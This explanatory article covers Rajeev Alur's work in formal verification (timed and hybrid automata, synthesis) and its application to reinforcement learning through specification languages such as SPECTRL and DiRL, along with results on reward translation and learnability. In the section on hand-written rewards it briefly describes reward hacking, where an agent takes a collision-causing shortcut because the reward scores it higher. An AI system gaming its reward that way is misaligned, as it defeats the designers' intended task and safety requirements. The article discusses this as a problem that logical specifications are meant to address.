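# Rajeev Alur on specification-guided reinforcement learning and assured autonomy

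## Who is Rajeev Alur, and which ideas did he bring from verification to machine learning?

Rajeev Alur is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who works in formal methods, which uses logic and automata theory to establish whether a computer system does what its designers require. He is best known for the timed automaton, a mathematical model of systems whose correctness depends on timing, which he and David Dill introduced in 1990. Since 2019 he and several co-authors have applied ideas from formal methods to reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error how to act.

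*Rajeev Alur*, his Penn Engineering faculty page, lists a bachelor's degree from the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur in 1987 and a doctorate from Stanford in 1991. He then worked at Bell Labs for six years and joined Penn in 1997. He now directs Penn's ASSET, a center for trustworthy AI. He and Dill won the first Computer-Aided Verification Award in 2008 and the first Alonzo Church Award in 2016 for their work on timed automata. In 2024 he won the Knuth Prize, which goes to one person a year for lasting contributions to the foundations of computer science. SIGACT, which co-sponsors the prize, credits him in its citation, *2024 Knuth Prize*, with a series of new models of computation and reports that he has advised 45 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. The European Association for Theoretical Computer Science (EATCS) gave him its award in 2025.

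When Alur received the Knuth Prize, he told his department, Penn CIS, that AI raises "new challenges to ensure that society can trust such systems", and that these challenges will motivate his future research. He writes on his homepage that he is trying to build logical reasoning into learning algorithms because driverless cars and medical devices increasingly depend on machine learning, and their users need guarantees of safety.

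### Formal verification and temporal logic

Formal verification means proving, by mathematics or exhaustive computation, that a model of a system meets a stated requirement, whereas testing tries the system on some inputs. In *Formal Verification of Hybrid Systems*, Alur (2011) describes how the designer first builds a model with a precise mathematical meaning, then analyses it against the requirements, and only then generates the implementation. The proof applies only to the model, so if a model of a car leaves out worn brakes, the proof does not cover them.

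The requirement has to be precise too. A specification is a logical formula that says which runs of the system count as doing the task, where a run is the sequence of states or events that the system goes through. Temporal logic is the usual language for such formulas, and linear temporal logic (LTL) is its most common form. It adds operators such as "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial that Alur co-wrote, give the example of a warehouse robot. Let g be true when the robot is at its target and o be true when it is at an obstacle. The task is then

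Eventually g ∧ Always ¬o

A run that reaches the target at step 40 but hits a shelf at step 12 does not satisfy the formula, and neither does a run that avoids every shelf but never reaches the target. The operators can also be nested. For example, "Always Eventually g" requires the robot to keep returning to g, as it would on a patrol.

For a model with finitely many states, a computer can determine whether every run satisfies such a formula, a process called model checking. The standard method represents the model and the specification as automata, which are graphs whose paths are runs. It combines the model with an automaton for the runs that violate the specification, then searches the combined graph for a path that both permit. For endless runs, this means finding a reachable cycle through a suitable state. If the search finds one, the designer can study that bad run. If it finds none,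 the model satisfies the specification.

### Timed automata

LTL can express the order of events but not the time between them. "The gate eventually closes after the train approaches" is true even if the gate takes an hour to close. One remedy is to divide time into equal ticks and count them, but the designer then has to choose the tick length in advance, and the model misses whatever happens between ticks. In *A theory of timed automata*, the journal version of their 1990 work, Alur and Dill (1994) describe an automaton in which the delay between an event a and the following b must keep shrinking: 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and so on. Such runs exist when time is real-valued, but not when it advances in ticks of a fixed length, however short.

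So they kept time continuous and added clocks to an ordinary finite automaton. A clock is a real-valued variable that starts at 0 and grows at rate 1. Each transition may have a guard, a condition on the clocks that must hold when the transition occurs. Guards compare clocks with constants, as in x < 2 or x ≥ 5, and may combine these comparisons with "and" and "not". A transition may also reset some of the clocks to 0.

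Their first example has two states, s₀ and s₁, and one clock x. On event a the automaton moves from s₀ to s₁ and resets x. On event b it moves back, but only if x < 2. Because x measures the time since the last a, the automaton accepts exactly the runs where a and b alternate and each b comes less than 2 time units after the preceding a.

The difficulty is that the full state of this little machine is a pair, the current location and the value of x, and x can take uncountably many values. No search can visit them all. What saves the situation is that most differences between clock values have no effect. The guard compares x with a whole number, so the automaton behaves alike at x = 0.3 and x = 0.8: the guard holds at both, and as time passes both values next arrive at 1. Above 2, the largest constant in any guard, the exact value has no further effect at all. The clock values fall into six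 classes, which Alur and Dill call regions:

| Region | Does the guard x < 2 hold? | Next region as time passes |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | yes | 0 < x < 1 |
| 0 < x < 1 | yes | x = 1 |
| x = 1 | yes | 1 < x < 2 |
| 1 < x < 2 | yes | x = 2 |
| x = 2 | no | x > 2 |
| x > 2 | no | none, x stays here |

Two locations and six regions make twelve combinations. The region automaton, an ordinary finite graph on these combinations, replaces the infinite system. Only five of the combinations are reachable here. The start is s₀ with x = 0. Event a always leads to s₁ with x = 0. From there, b can occur while x is between 0 and 1, equal to 1, or between 1 and 2, and each case leads back to s₀ with x in that region.

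With several clocks, the order in which they reach the next whole number also matters. If x and y are both between 0 and 1, the larger will reach 1 first, so a guard x = 1 followed by a guard y = 1 is possible only if x was ahead. A region therefore fixes the whole-number part of each clock up to its largest constant, whether the fractional part is zero, and the order of the fractional parts. Two clocks with largest constants 2 and 1 give 28 regions. In general, the number is at most k! · 2ᵏ · ∏(2cₓ + 2) for k clocks, where cₓ is the largest constant for clock x. This bound is loose (it gives 192 for the case with 28), but the theory only requires the number of regions to be finite.

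A computer can decide whether a timed automaton has any acceptable run, and whether it can ever reach a given bad location. Alur's 1999 survey *Timed Automata* illustrates this with a railroad crossing. When a train approaches, a controller waits exactly 1 time unit and then signals the gate to lower, which takes at most 1 more unit. The train needs more than 2 units to reach the crossing. Without the clocks, the model would allow the train to enter right after approaching, while the gate is still open, but a search that includes the clocks shows that this cannot happen.

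The problem is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with a modest amount of memory, but every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case. Alur explains that, in practice, tools merge many regions into larger convex sets called zones, which usually leaves far fewer cases to check.

Alur and Dill proved that no algorithm can decide whether a timed automaton accepts every possible timed run. It follows that no algorithm can always decide whether all runs of one timed automaton are also runs of another, which is the natural way to check whether a system meets its specification. They made this check decidable by requiring the specification automaton to be deterministic, with at most one run for any sequence of timed events. Alur also notes that reachability becomes undecidable once guards may contain a constraint such as x = 2y.

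### Hybrid automata

In *Hybrid Automata*, Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues generalised timed automata, whose clocks measure only time, to systems such as aircraft controllers that also have to deal with speed, pressure and temperature. A hybrid automaton has a finite set of modes, each with its own differential equations describing how these quantities change, and rules for switching between modes. A mode may also have an invariant, a condition that must hold while the system stays in that mode.

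A thermostat is the standard example. *The theory of hybrid automata* has a version with two modes and one variable, the temperature x:

- In the mode Off the temperature falls according to ẋ = −0.1x. The heater may come on once x < 19, and the invariant x ≥ 18 forces it on at 18 degrees at the latest.
- In the mode On the temperature rises according to ẋ = 5 − 0.1x. The heater may go off once x > 21, and must do so by 22.

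With the heater off, a temperature that starts at 20 degrees is 20e^(−0.1t) after t time units. It reaches 19 at about t = 0.51 and 18 at about t = 1.05. The heater comes on at some point between those times, but the model doesn't specify when, so a proof of safety has to cover every possible moment.

A timed automaton is the special case in which every continuous variable has rate 1, and even small extensions of it can make reachability undecidable. Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues (1995), in *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems*, show this for clocks that run at two different speeds. Their proof uses two-counter machines, which can add 1 to either of two counters, subtract 1, and test for zero. These machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can tell in general whether one of them will halt. A clock value of 1/2ⁿ represents the counter value n, so the automaton adds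 1 to the counter by halving the clock value. To do this, it first sets up an ordinary clock z that will read 1/2ⁿ at the end of the current time unit. At some freely chosen moment before then, it starts a clock z′ that runs twice as fast, along with a second ordinary clock, and the run continues only if z = z′ at the end. The two are equal only if z′ has been running for exactly half of 1/2ⁿ, which is then the value on the second ordinary clock. An algorithm for reachability would therefore solve the halting problem.

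The proof depends on comparing the fast clock with the slow one. If guards compare clocks only with constants, rescaling turns the system back into a timed automaton and the problem is decidable again. But clocks that can stop and restart make the problem undecidable even with these guards. The thermostat, with its exponential curves, is well outside the decidable cases.

Verification tools for hybrid systems are therefore not guaranteed to reach a yes-or-no answer for every system. Alur's 2011 overview describes two main approaches. The first computes the set of reachable states step by step from the initial ones. HyTech, the first model checker of this kind, represented these sets as polyhedra, but the computation may never end. When the equations produce curves, later tools enclose the curve in a slightly larger polyhedron. The system is safe if the enclosure contains no unsafe state,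 but an unsafe state in the enclosure may come from either a real fault or a loose enclosure.

The second route replaces computing reachable sets with finding an inductive invariant, a property that holds in every initial state, fails in every unsafe state, and is preserved by every step of the system. For the thermostat, "x is between 18 and 22" works. It holds at 20 degrees. While the heater is off, the temperature only falls and cannot go below 18, and while the heater is on, it only rises and cannot go above 22. For harder dynamics, the designer can use a barrier certificate, a function ψ of the state that is nonnegative in all initial states, negative in all unsafe ones, and increasing along the flow wherever ψ = 0, so that a trajectory reaching this boundary turns back inwards. Finding the invariant is the hard part, and in 2011 Alur called generating invariants automatically an active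 area of research.

These techniques bear on machine learning quite directly, since a later tool, Verisig, checks neural network controllers by translating them into hybrid automata.

Hybrid automata are awkward for large designs because they are flat graphs, with no hierarchy of parts and subparts. CHARON, a modelling language from Alur and his colleagues, was one of several responses to this problem. It lets a designer describe a hybrid system as components that run side by side, and reason about the whole from the parts. SIGACT credits Alur with a crucial role in establishing cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process, as a distinct discipline. MIT Press published his textbook on the subject, *Principles of Cyber-Physical Systems*, in 2015.

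### What a team can enforce, and programs from specifications

Model checking treats all the choices in a system alike and checks whether every run is good. In a system of several agents, a designer often also wants to know what some agents can bring about when the others do not cooperate. Linear-time formulas describe all runs, and branching-time formulas can also state that some run exists. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, added formulas about the runs that can result when particular agents follow a strategy in a game. A designer can write that the gate controller has a strategy that keeps the gate closed whenever a train is inside, whatever the train does, or that two robots together can get a table through a door, although neither has a strategy for doing so alone.

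Computing a strategy is a short step from deciding whether one exists. In Alur's 2011 account, synthesis traditionally takes a specification of the desired behavior (the "what") and assumptions about the environment (the "where"), and computes an implementation (the "how"). Specifications in GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic common in work on robot controllers, follow this form by requiring the robot to meet its guarantees if the environment satisfies the assumptions. For example, the robot might have to visit every room again and again, assuming that a closed door always eventually reopens. Full LTL synthesis can take time doubly exponential in the size of the formula, whereas GR(1) synthesis takes time polynomial in the number of states. The resulting GR(1) controller is correct by construction as long as the assumptions hold.

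For ordinary programs, Alur and his collaborators introduced a different approach in 2013, called syntax-guided synthesis, or SyGuS. The user supplies a logical specification and a grammar that limits what the program may look like. For example, the specification might ask for a function f(x, y) that is at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them, and the grammar might permit variables, comparisons and "if-then-else". A solver searches the expressions the grammar allows, checks candidates against the specification, and can return "if x ≤ y then y else x". The grammar keeps the search manageable and lets users say what sort of answer they would accept. SyGuS was a core part of ExCAPE, a large US National Science Foundation project that Alur led. SIGACT reports that SyGuS has an annual solver competition and has led to tools at Amazon's cloud division, Google and Microsoft.

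### Reinforcement learning and the unknown environment

All of these methods start with a model that the designer has written down, whereas reinforcement learning starts without a complete one. Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. Jothimurugan and colleagues define an MDP as a tuple (S, A, η₀, T), where S is a set of states, A is a set of actions, η₀ is a distribution over initial states, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. In one state of their example, action a₁ leads to either of two other states with probability 0.5 each.

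A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. It assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. Together, a policy and an MDP determine how likely every run is. To say which policies are good, practitioners normally write a reward function r, which gives a number to each pair of state and action. The agent then tries to maximise the expected total. Over an endless run the total usually discounts later rewards,

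J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Over a fixed number of steps the agent can simply add the rewards up. A specification gives a different measure of the same policy, the probability that a run satisfies the formula. SPECTRL, a language for stating tasks that Alur developed with Kishor Jothimurugan and Osbert Bastani, builds on that measure.

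If the designer knew T, classical algorithms such as value iteration could compute the best policy. In reinforcement learning, the agent knows the states and the actions but not T. It has access only to a simulator, which may be a computer program or the physical robot itself. The simulator's two operations are "reset", which puts the system in an initial state, and "step", which carries out an action and returns the next state. An agent that tries a₁ a thousand times will see each of the two outcomes about half the time. It can estimate the probability from these results, but it never learns that the value is exactly 0.5, and it has no data about actions it has not tried.

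## How can a logical specification replace a hand-written reward?

A reward function has to define the task and give the agent enough feedback along the way to learn it. In their 2025 tutorial, Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that people who write rewards by hand end up using one set of numbers for both. The warehouse robot's task is easy to state (deliver the box and hit nothing), but the numbers are harder to choose. Suppose a delivery adds 10 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.1 and a collision subtracts 1. A shortcut that saves 20 steps but scrapes a shelf then scores 1 more than the clean route, and a good learning algorithm may well find it. This problem is known as reward hacking, and Jothimurugan's 2023 thesis, which Alur supervised, lists it among the reasons to start from a logical specification.

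For some tasks, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can express the goal. One example is "go to t, then return to s" in a corridor with s at one end, t at the other and m in the middle. At m, the robot should move towards t on the way out and towards s on the way back, but the reward for moving towards t from m is the same both times. A policy that depends only on the robot's position has the same problem because it must treat both visits to m alike, so the robot has to remember whether it has been to t.

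### The SPECTRL language

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a paper they first presented in 2019, introduced SPECTRL, a small language for such tasks and a tool that compiles it into rewards. It has four constructs:

- **achieve b**: the run reaches a state where b is true.
- **φ ensuring b**: the run satisfies φ, and b is true at every step.
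- **φ₁; φ₂**: the run first satisfies φ₁ and then φ₂.
- **φ₁ or φ₂**: the run satisfies at least one of the two.

Here b is a predicate, a yes-or-no test on a single state, such as "within distance 1 of the point q". Users can write any test that a program can compute from the state. If a kitchen robot's state does not record whether a cup is clean, users cannot write a SPECTRL formula that requires a clean cup. "Achieve" and "ensuring" correspond to "eventually" and "always", but the language has no counterpart to "Always Eventually g", so it cannot express endless patrols, which belong to the class of tasks for which Alur and others later proved impossibility results.

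The paper's running example is a robot that must reach q and then p while avoiding an obstacle O and keeping some fuel:

achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O ∧ fuel > 0)

### From a formula to a reward

Giving a reward of 1 to every run that satisfies the formula and 0 to the rest would represent the task accurately, but an untrained agent would almost never earn the 1. SPECTRL therefore measures the degree to which a run satisfies the formula. The user supplies a score for each basic predicate that is positive exactly when the predicate holds. For "reach q", the score can be 1 minus the distance to q, and for "avoid O", it can be the distance to O. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Achieve" takes the highest score at any step of the run, and "ensuring" takes the lowest.

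A task monitor keeps track of all this while the robot moves. It is a finite automaton with registers that hold real numbers, and SPECTRL builds it from the formula. In the example the monitor has four states. The robot starts in state 1, moves to state 2 on reaching q, passes through state 3 once the monitor has confirmed that the constraints still hold, and ends in state 4 on reaching p. Suppose a run ends with these values in the registers:

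| Register | Content | Value |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 minus the distance to q, when the robot counts q as reached | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 1 minus the distance to p, when the robot counts p as reached | 0.3 |
| x₃ | smallest distance to O during the run | 0.2 |
| x₄ | lowest fuel level during the run | 3 |

The reward is the smallest of the four values, 0.2. It is positive, so the run succeeds. A run that touched O would have x₃ = 0 and would fail, however much fuel it had left. Because the minimum compares distances with fuel, the reward depends on the units chosen. If the user rescaled fuel so that 3 became 0.05, fuel would set the reward instead. The user still does some of a reward designer's work in choosing these scales, but that work no longer changes which runs count as successes.

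The policy receives the monitor state and the registers along with the robot's position, which gives it the memory the corridor task required. SPECTRL also adds the monitor's transitions to the available actions, so the policy chooses when to take them. When the robot comes within 0.9 of q, for example, the policy can count q as reached at once, for a score of 0.1, or move the robot closer first.

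One gap remains. A run that never reaches the final monitor state would get a reward of minus infinity, and early in training that is nearly every run. SPECTRL gives these runs partial credit instead:

α + 2C(d − D) + L

Here α is the closest the run came to leaving its last monitor state, and C is an upper bound on the absolute value of α. The length of the longest path from the start of the monitor to that state is d, the largest such d is D, and L is a number below the score of every completed run. In the example, D = 3. Suppose C = 10 and all completed runs score above 0, so L can be 0. A run that gets no closer than 5 units to q stays in monitor state 1, has α = 1 − 5 = −4, and receives −4 − 60 = −64. A run that reaches q, moves on to monitor state 3 and gets no closer than 7 units to p receives −6 − 20 = −26. Since α can vary by at most 2C, getting further through the monitor never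 lowers the reward.

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that if one run had a higher reward than another before this shaping, it still does afterwards. The best policy in a deterministic environment therefore stays the best. In a random environment, however, the agent maximises its average reward, and shaping can change which policy has the highest average. Suppose completed runs score 0.2. Policy A completes the task half the time and otherwise gets −64, while policy B completes it 40% of the time and otherwise gets −26. The averages are about −32 for A and −15.5 for B, so training favours B, although A completes the task more often. The robot in their tests moved with random noise, so the support for shaping there comes from experiments rather than the proof.

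Reward machines, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed in 2018, are also finite automata that record progress through a task. But the user has to write the automaton and the reward for each state by hand, whereas SPECTRL generates both from the formula. Reward machines also lack registers, so they cannot store how close the robot came to the obstacle.

In the 2019 tests, a simulated point robot had 40 steps to complete each of seven tasks. The simplest was to reach one point while avoiding a square obstacle, and the longest was to visit five points in order. The tests compared SPECTRL with TLTL, which uses a min/max score directly as the reward, and with the constrained cross-entropy method. Jothimurugan and colleagues report that SPECTRL reached a success rate of at least 97% on every task, although on the two longest it came close to 100% in only four of five training runs.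 The other two methods did poorly on tasks with three or more points to visit. Neither has a memory, and at (5, 0) the right move depends on whether the robot has already been to (5, 10). The tests did not include reward machines, which do have a memory, so the results are better evidence for the monitor than for the language. Without partial credit, SPECTRL's learning algorithm made no progress unless it happened on a policy that reached the end of the monitor.

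### Choosing between routes

SPECTRL can choose badly when a specification offers alternatives joined by "or". In *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur (2020) ran it on a robot that had to cross a building of 9 or 16 rooms by one of two routes, and SPECTRL sometimes settled on the wrong route. It rewards progress on the current subtask, so the agent tends to take whichever first step is easier, even if that step leads to a dead end.

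In their alternative, the user marks subgoal regions, such as doorways. The agent learns a short policy for each move between neighbouring regions, and value iteration then finds the best sequence of moves. Planning is complicated by differences between states within a region. For example, a robot that cannot reverse leaves a doorway much more easily if it is facing the right way. One version of the algorithm, R-AVI, plans for the worst state in each region and comes with a bound on how far the result can fall below the best policy. Even small differences within a region loosen this bound. With γ = 0.9, five regions and discounted transition probabilities that vary by just 0.001 within a region, it allows a loss of 0.53 on a task where the most an agent can earn is 1. The practical version, A-AVI, plans with averages, observes where the robot actually arrives, retrains from those states and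 plans again. It has no guarantee, but it clearly outperformed SPECTRL in both buildings, as well as HIRO, which gets no subgoal regions from the user. The learned moves could also be reused, so when the researchers put an obstacle in the middle room, the robot needed only a few new samples to find a way round.

*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) combines this kind of planning with SPECTRL, so that the regions come from the formula. Its algorithm, DiRL, first turns the formula into an abstract graph. Each vertex is a region to reach, and each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to the next while respecting the constraints. "Achieve" produces a single edge, "ensuring" restricts the permitted runs on every edge, a sequence joins the end of one graph to the next, and "or" makes two graphs share a starting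 vertex. The graph has at most one vertex more than the formula has operators.

In one example, a robot starts in the bottom-left of nine rooms. It must visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room and then go to the top-right one, while avoiding an obstacle. The graph has four edges, two for each route. It doesn't show walls, so the agent has to discover from experience that there is no direct way from the bottom-right room to the top-right.

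Suppose that the best policies the agent can learn have these success rates (the numbers are invented):

| Route | First subtask | Second subtask | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| via top-left | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| via bottom-right | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

A greedy learner chooses the bottom-right room, because 0.95 is more than 0.9, and then fails 19 times out of 20. DiRL instead compares whole routes with Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard way to find a shortest path in a graph. Because the algorithm adds edge lengths but probabilities have to be multiplied, DiRL sets each edge's length to −log P, where P is the probability that the edge's policy succeeds. The shortest path is then the one with the highest product of probabilities.

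DiRL trains a policy only when the search needs its cost. In the example, it first trains the two policies that leave the starting room, which cost 0.051 to the bottom-right room and 0.105 to the top-left. The search continues from the bottom-right room because its cost is lower. DiRL trains the policy from there to the top-right room and finds that the whole route costs 3.05. Reaching the top-left room costs less than that, so the search continues from there and finds a route to the top-right that costs 0.21. No unexplored room has a lower cost, so the search stops. If there had been a third route whose first subtask succeeded only half the time, at a cost of 0.69, DiRL would never have trained a policy for that route's second subtask.

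DiRL also trains the policies in this order because the policy for the second subtask has to start where the first one leaves the robot, and those states aren't known until the first policy is trained. DiRL then starts its practice runs from those states, which requires a simulator that can restart from any state the agent has already seen. The usual setting provides only "reset" and "step", and a physical robot can't restart this way. The paper's suggested workaround is to run the earlier policies from the beginning each time and continue from wherever they arrive, which would take more steps.

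Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a route with total edge weight c succeeds with probability at least e⁻ᶜ, so DiRL looks for the route with the best lower bound. It does not guarantee the best policy. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path when edge weights are fixed, but here an edge's weight depends on how the robot reached the region where that edge starts. DiRL also commits to a single route, so its policy cannot switch routes even if the best continuation depends on which door the robot used to enter a room.

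In the 2021 tests, the researchers compared DiRL with SPECTRL, TLTL, abstract value iteration and two families of reward-machine algorithms, for which they wrote the machines by hand. In the 16-room building, they set five tasks of increasing length. DiRL learned good policies for all five, while none of the other methods got past the second. The number of steps DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph. In another set of tasks, a simulated robot arm had to approach a block, grip it, lift it and carry it to a target, and in one version also choose between two such tasks. Only DiRL learned these. According to the 2025 tutorial, pick-and-place took fewer than 400,000 samples. Part of DiRL's large advantage may come from its ability to restart from intermediate states, which SPECTRL, for one, does not use.

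### Policies for any order of subtasks

DiRL's policies suit the route they were trained for. In *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023) wanted policies that work when subtasks come in any order. One example is a small racing car that has to drive any track made of five types of segment. They treat training as a game in which an opponent picks the next segment, so the car's position at the end of a segment is valued according to the worst segment that could follow. Suppose a car that leaves a bend close to the wall has a 95% chance of completing a straight next and a 40% chance of completing a left turn, while a car that leaves in the middle of the track has chances of 90% and 85%. Training favours the middle, because its lower chance is 85% rather than 40%. In tests with up to 25 segments, and in a rooms environment with up to five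 subtasks, the resulting policies beat four alternatives, including separate training for each segment. The researchers prove that a version of the method for finitely many states converges to the optimal solution of the game, but the proof does not cover the car, which has continuous states. The user still has to supply the list of subtasks.

### Coarse and unfamiliar specifications

Researchers elsewhere have since taken up two practical problems, in projects of which Alur is not an author. One is that a specification can be correct and still too coarse to learn from. For example, the region "middle room" may include a pit from which the robot cannot escape. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, a program that looks for edges of the abstract graph where the agent keeps failing and tries four repairs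 in turn:

- It shrinks the target region to the part the agent has managed to reach, and widens the area to avoid around places where it failed.
- It adds a waypoint between the two regions.
- It removes starting states from which the agent tends to fail.
- It looks for a detour through another region in the graph.

The researchers prove that every run that satisfies the repaired specification also satisfies the original, but a repair can also rule out runs that satisfy the original. In a maze of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from near 0% to about 60%, and on randomly generated mazes from about 20% to about 60%. Training took 390 seconds on average instead of 240. The gains are large, but the success rates are still well below the researchers' 99% target. AutoSpec also needs some successful runs to learn from. With LSTS, an algorithm that spreads its training over all edges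 at once, some edges had no successes, and AutoSpec could not repair them.

The other problem is a specification that the agent has never seen. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, tested five methods that are supposed to follow new LTL formulas without further training. Their benchmark has 19 environment variants, among them a grid of letters, a field of coloured zones and a robot arm. The table gives success rates on finite tasks, for formulas like those in training and then for unfamiliar ones:

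| Method | Letters | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% → 1% | 58% → 4% | 37% → 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% → 66% | 85% → 63% | 90% → 82% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% → 79% | 92% → 69% | 96% → 75% |
| DeepLTL | 83% → 70% | 84% → 71% | 98% → 95% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% → 94% | 98% → 96% | 100% → 100% |

GenZ-LTL, which comes from the same group as the benchmark, gives its policy only the current subgoal rather than the whole formula, so a long or unfamiliar formula changes the policy's input little. DiRL also trains on one subtask at a time, but neither it nor SPECTRL is in the benchmark, which covers only methods designed for new formulas. Even GenZ-LTL succeeded less often on the letter grid as Guo and colleagues made the sequences longer and added more letters to avoid.

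## What can and cannot be guaranteed when an agent learns from a specification?

SPECTRL and many similar tools turn a formula into a reward and then run an ordinary learning algorithm. This works only if the policy that earns the most reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Early conversions did not always meet this condition. One from 2014 gave wrong results in some cases, and *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) credits Hahn and colleagues with finding the counterexamples in 2019. By 2021 there were many conversions, and their guarantees were hard to compare.

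Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a common definition of what a translation between specifications has to achieve. A learning task consists of an MDP and a specification. A translation takes everything in the task except the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know, and produces a new specification, usually a reward. It preserves optimality if every policy that is optimal for the new specification is also optimal for the old one, whatever the transition probabilities are. This last condition is the demanding one, because the designer has to fix the reward before the agent explores.

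The framework also allows reductions that change the environment, as long as the learner can simulate the new environment by calling "reset" and "step" in the old one. SPECTRL's addition of monitor states is one example. Another is a reduction for a task that discounts by 0.9 per step in some states and by 0.99 in the rest. To use 0.99 everywhere, the reduction sends the agent from the 0.9 states to a dead state with probability 1/11, and otherwise raises the immediate reward by 10%. The learner can do this with a random number generator, without knowing any transition probabilities.

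### Why discounted rewards can favour the wrong action

In their 2025 tutorial, Jothimurugan and colleagues use the task "eventually reach s₁". From the starting state, action a₁ leads to s₁ or to a dead end, each with probability 0.5. Action a₂ leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves on to s₁ with probability e at each step. For any e above zero, the wait may be long but ends with probability 1, so a₂ is the better action.

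The natural reward is 1 for every step in s₁. With discount factor γ, the expected totals are

a₁: γ / (2(1 − γ))

a₂: eγ² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γe))

For γ = 0.99 and e = 0.001, these come to 49.5 and about 8.9. An agent that maximises this reward learns a₁ and fails half the time, because the average wait is 1,000 steps and by then a reward of 1 is worth less than 0.0001. The preference flips at e = (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.0101 here. Raising γ to 0.9999 fixes the case e = 0.001, but for every γ there is a smaller e at which the error returns, and the learner doesn't know e.

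This example shows that one reward fails. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward works for every choice of transition probabilities, even if the reward may depend on the whole history of the run. They take any reward between 0 and 1 per step and any γ, in an environment of nearly the same shape. Suppose first that a₁ always reaches the goal and a₂ leads to an endless wait. Then a₁ must earn more discounted reward than a₂ by some margin.

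Suppose the probabilities change slightly, so that a₁ occasionally fails and the wait after a₂ has a tiny chance of ending at each step. The best action is now a₂, because it succeeds with probability 1. But if the chance of the wait ending is small enough, the agent is almost certain to spend the first few hundred steps waiting, as before. If γ = 0.99 and the margin was 1, all rewards after step 528 together are worth less than half the margin, so the reward still favours a₁. The same reasoning applies to safety specifications such as "always avoid the obstacle".

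### Average rewards

Averaging the reward over an endless run, instead of discounting it, removes the penalty for reaching the goal late. If the agent gets a reward of 0 per step before it reaches the goal and 1 per step afterward, its long-run average is 1 on every run that reaches the goal, whether that takes 10 steps or 10 million. Alur and colleagues show that this translation from specification to reward preserves optimality for reaching a goal, and that a similar one does so for safety.

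Translating a specification into average reward fails for patrol tasks. "Always Eventually b" holds on a run where b is true once every million steps, yet the average reward on that run is almost the same as if b never occurred. A route that certainly leads to this rare b is better under the formula than one that leads to b at every step but fails one time in a thousand, though the second may well have the higher average reward. Alur and colleagues prove that the translation fails for every reward machine whose only input is which propositions are true. They left open whether a machine that also takes the environment's states and actions as input could do better.

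*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that all LTL formulas can be translated into long-run average rewards, but the rewards need some memory of the past. The paper's example is a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. Without memory, a car that visits once and then stays parked has the same long-run average reward as a car that never left, because a single visit doesn't affect an average over infinitely many steps. A machine with three states (no visits, one visit, more than one) solves this by giving a reward of 1 per step only in the one-visit state.

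The general construction combines the environment with an automaton for the formula and looks for sets of states where the agent can stay forever and satisfy the formula. It uses only minimal sets, with a single permitted action in each state, and only runs that eventually commit to one of them earn an average reward of 1. A larger set may contain a smaller loop that violates the formula, and an agent rewarded just for staying in the set could circle there and still earn the full reward.

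The paper also gives a learning algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems and converges to the best policy. This settled another question from 2021, whether any algorithm could learn LTL tasks in the limit without extra information about the environment. But because the guarantee holds only in the limit, a user who stops training after a million steps has no bound on how far the policy is from the best one.

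### Two environments that look the same

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee provides such a deadline. The user chooses an error tolerance and an acceptable probability of failure, and the guarantee gives a number of samples that is enough for the algorithm to meet both. This number may depend on the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. Algorithms with PAC guarantees exist for discounted rewards.

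For LTL tasks, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, explain the difficulty with two small environments. In both, the agent starts in state g and wants to reach h eventually. Each action usually leaves it in g, but with probability p something happens:

| | Action a₁ leads to | Action a₂ leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | h, the goal | q, a dead end |
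| Environment 2 | q, a dead end | h, the goal |

An agent that knows which environment it is in can succeed with probability 1. But for any fixed policy, the success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can be close to optimal in both.

Suppose p is one in a million and the agent takes 1,000 samples. With probability 99.9% it never leaves g, and its data are then the same in either environment. Whatever policy the algorithm returns, it is a bad one in at least one of the two. To keep the probability of failure below δ in both, the algorithm needs at least

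N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1 this is 1,609 samples when p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. As p shrinks, the bound grows without limit, so no number fixed in advance can cover every environment.

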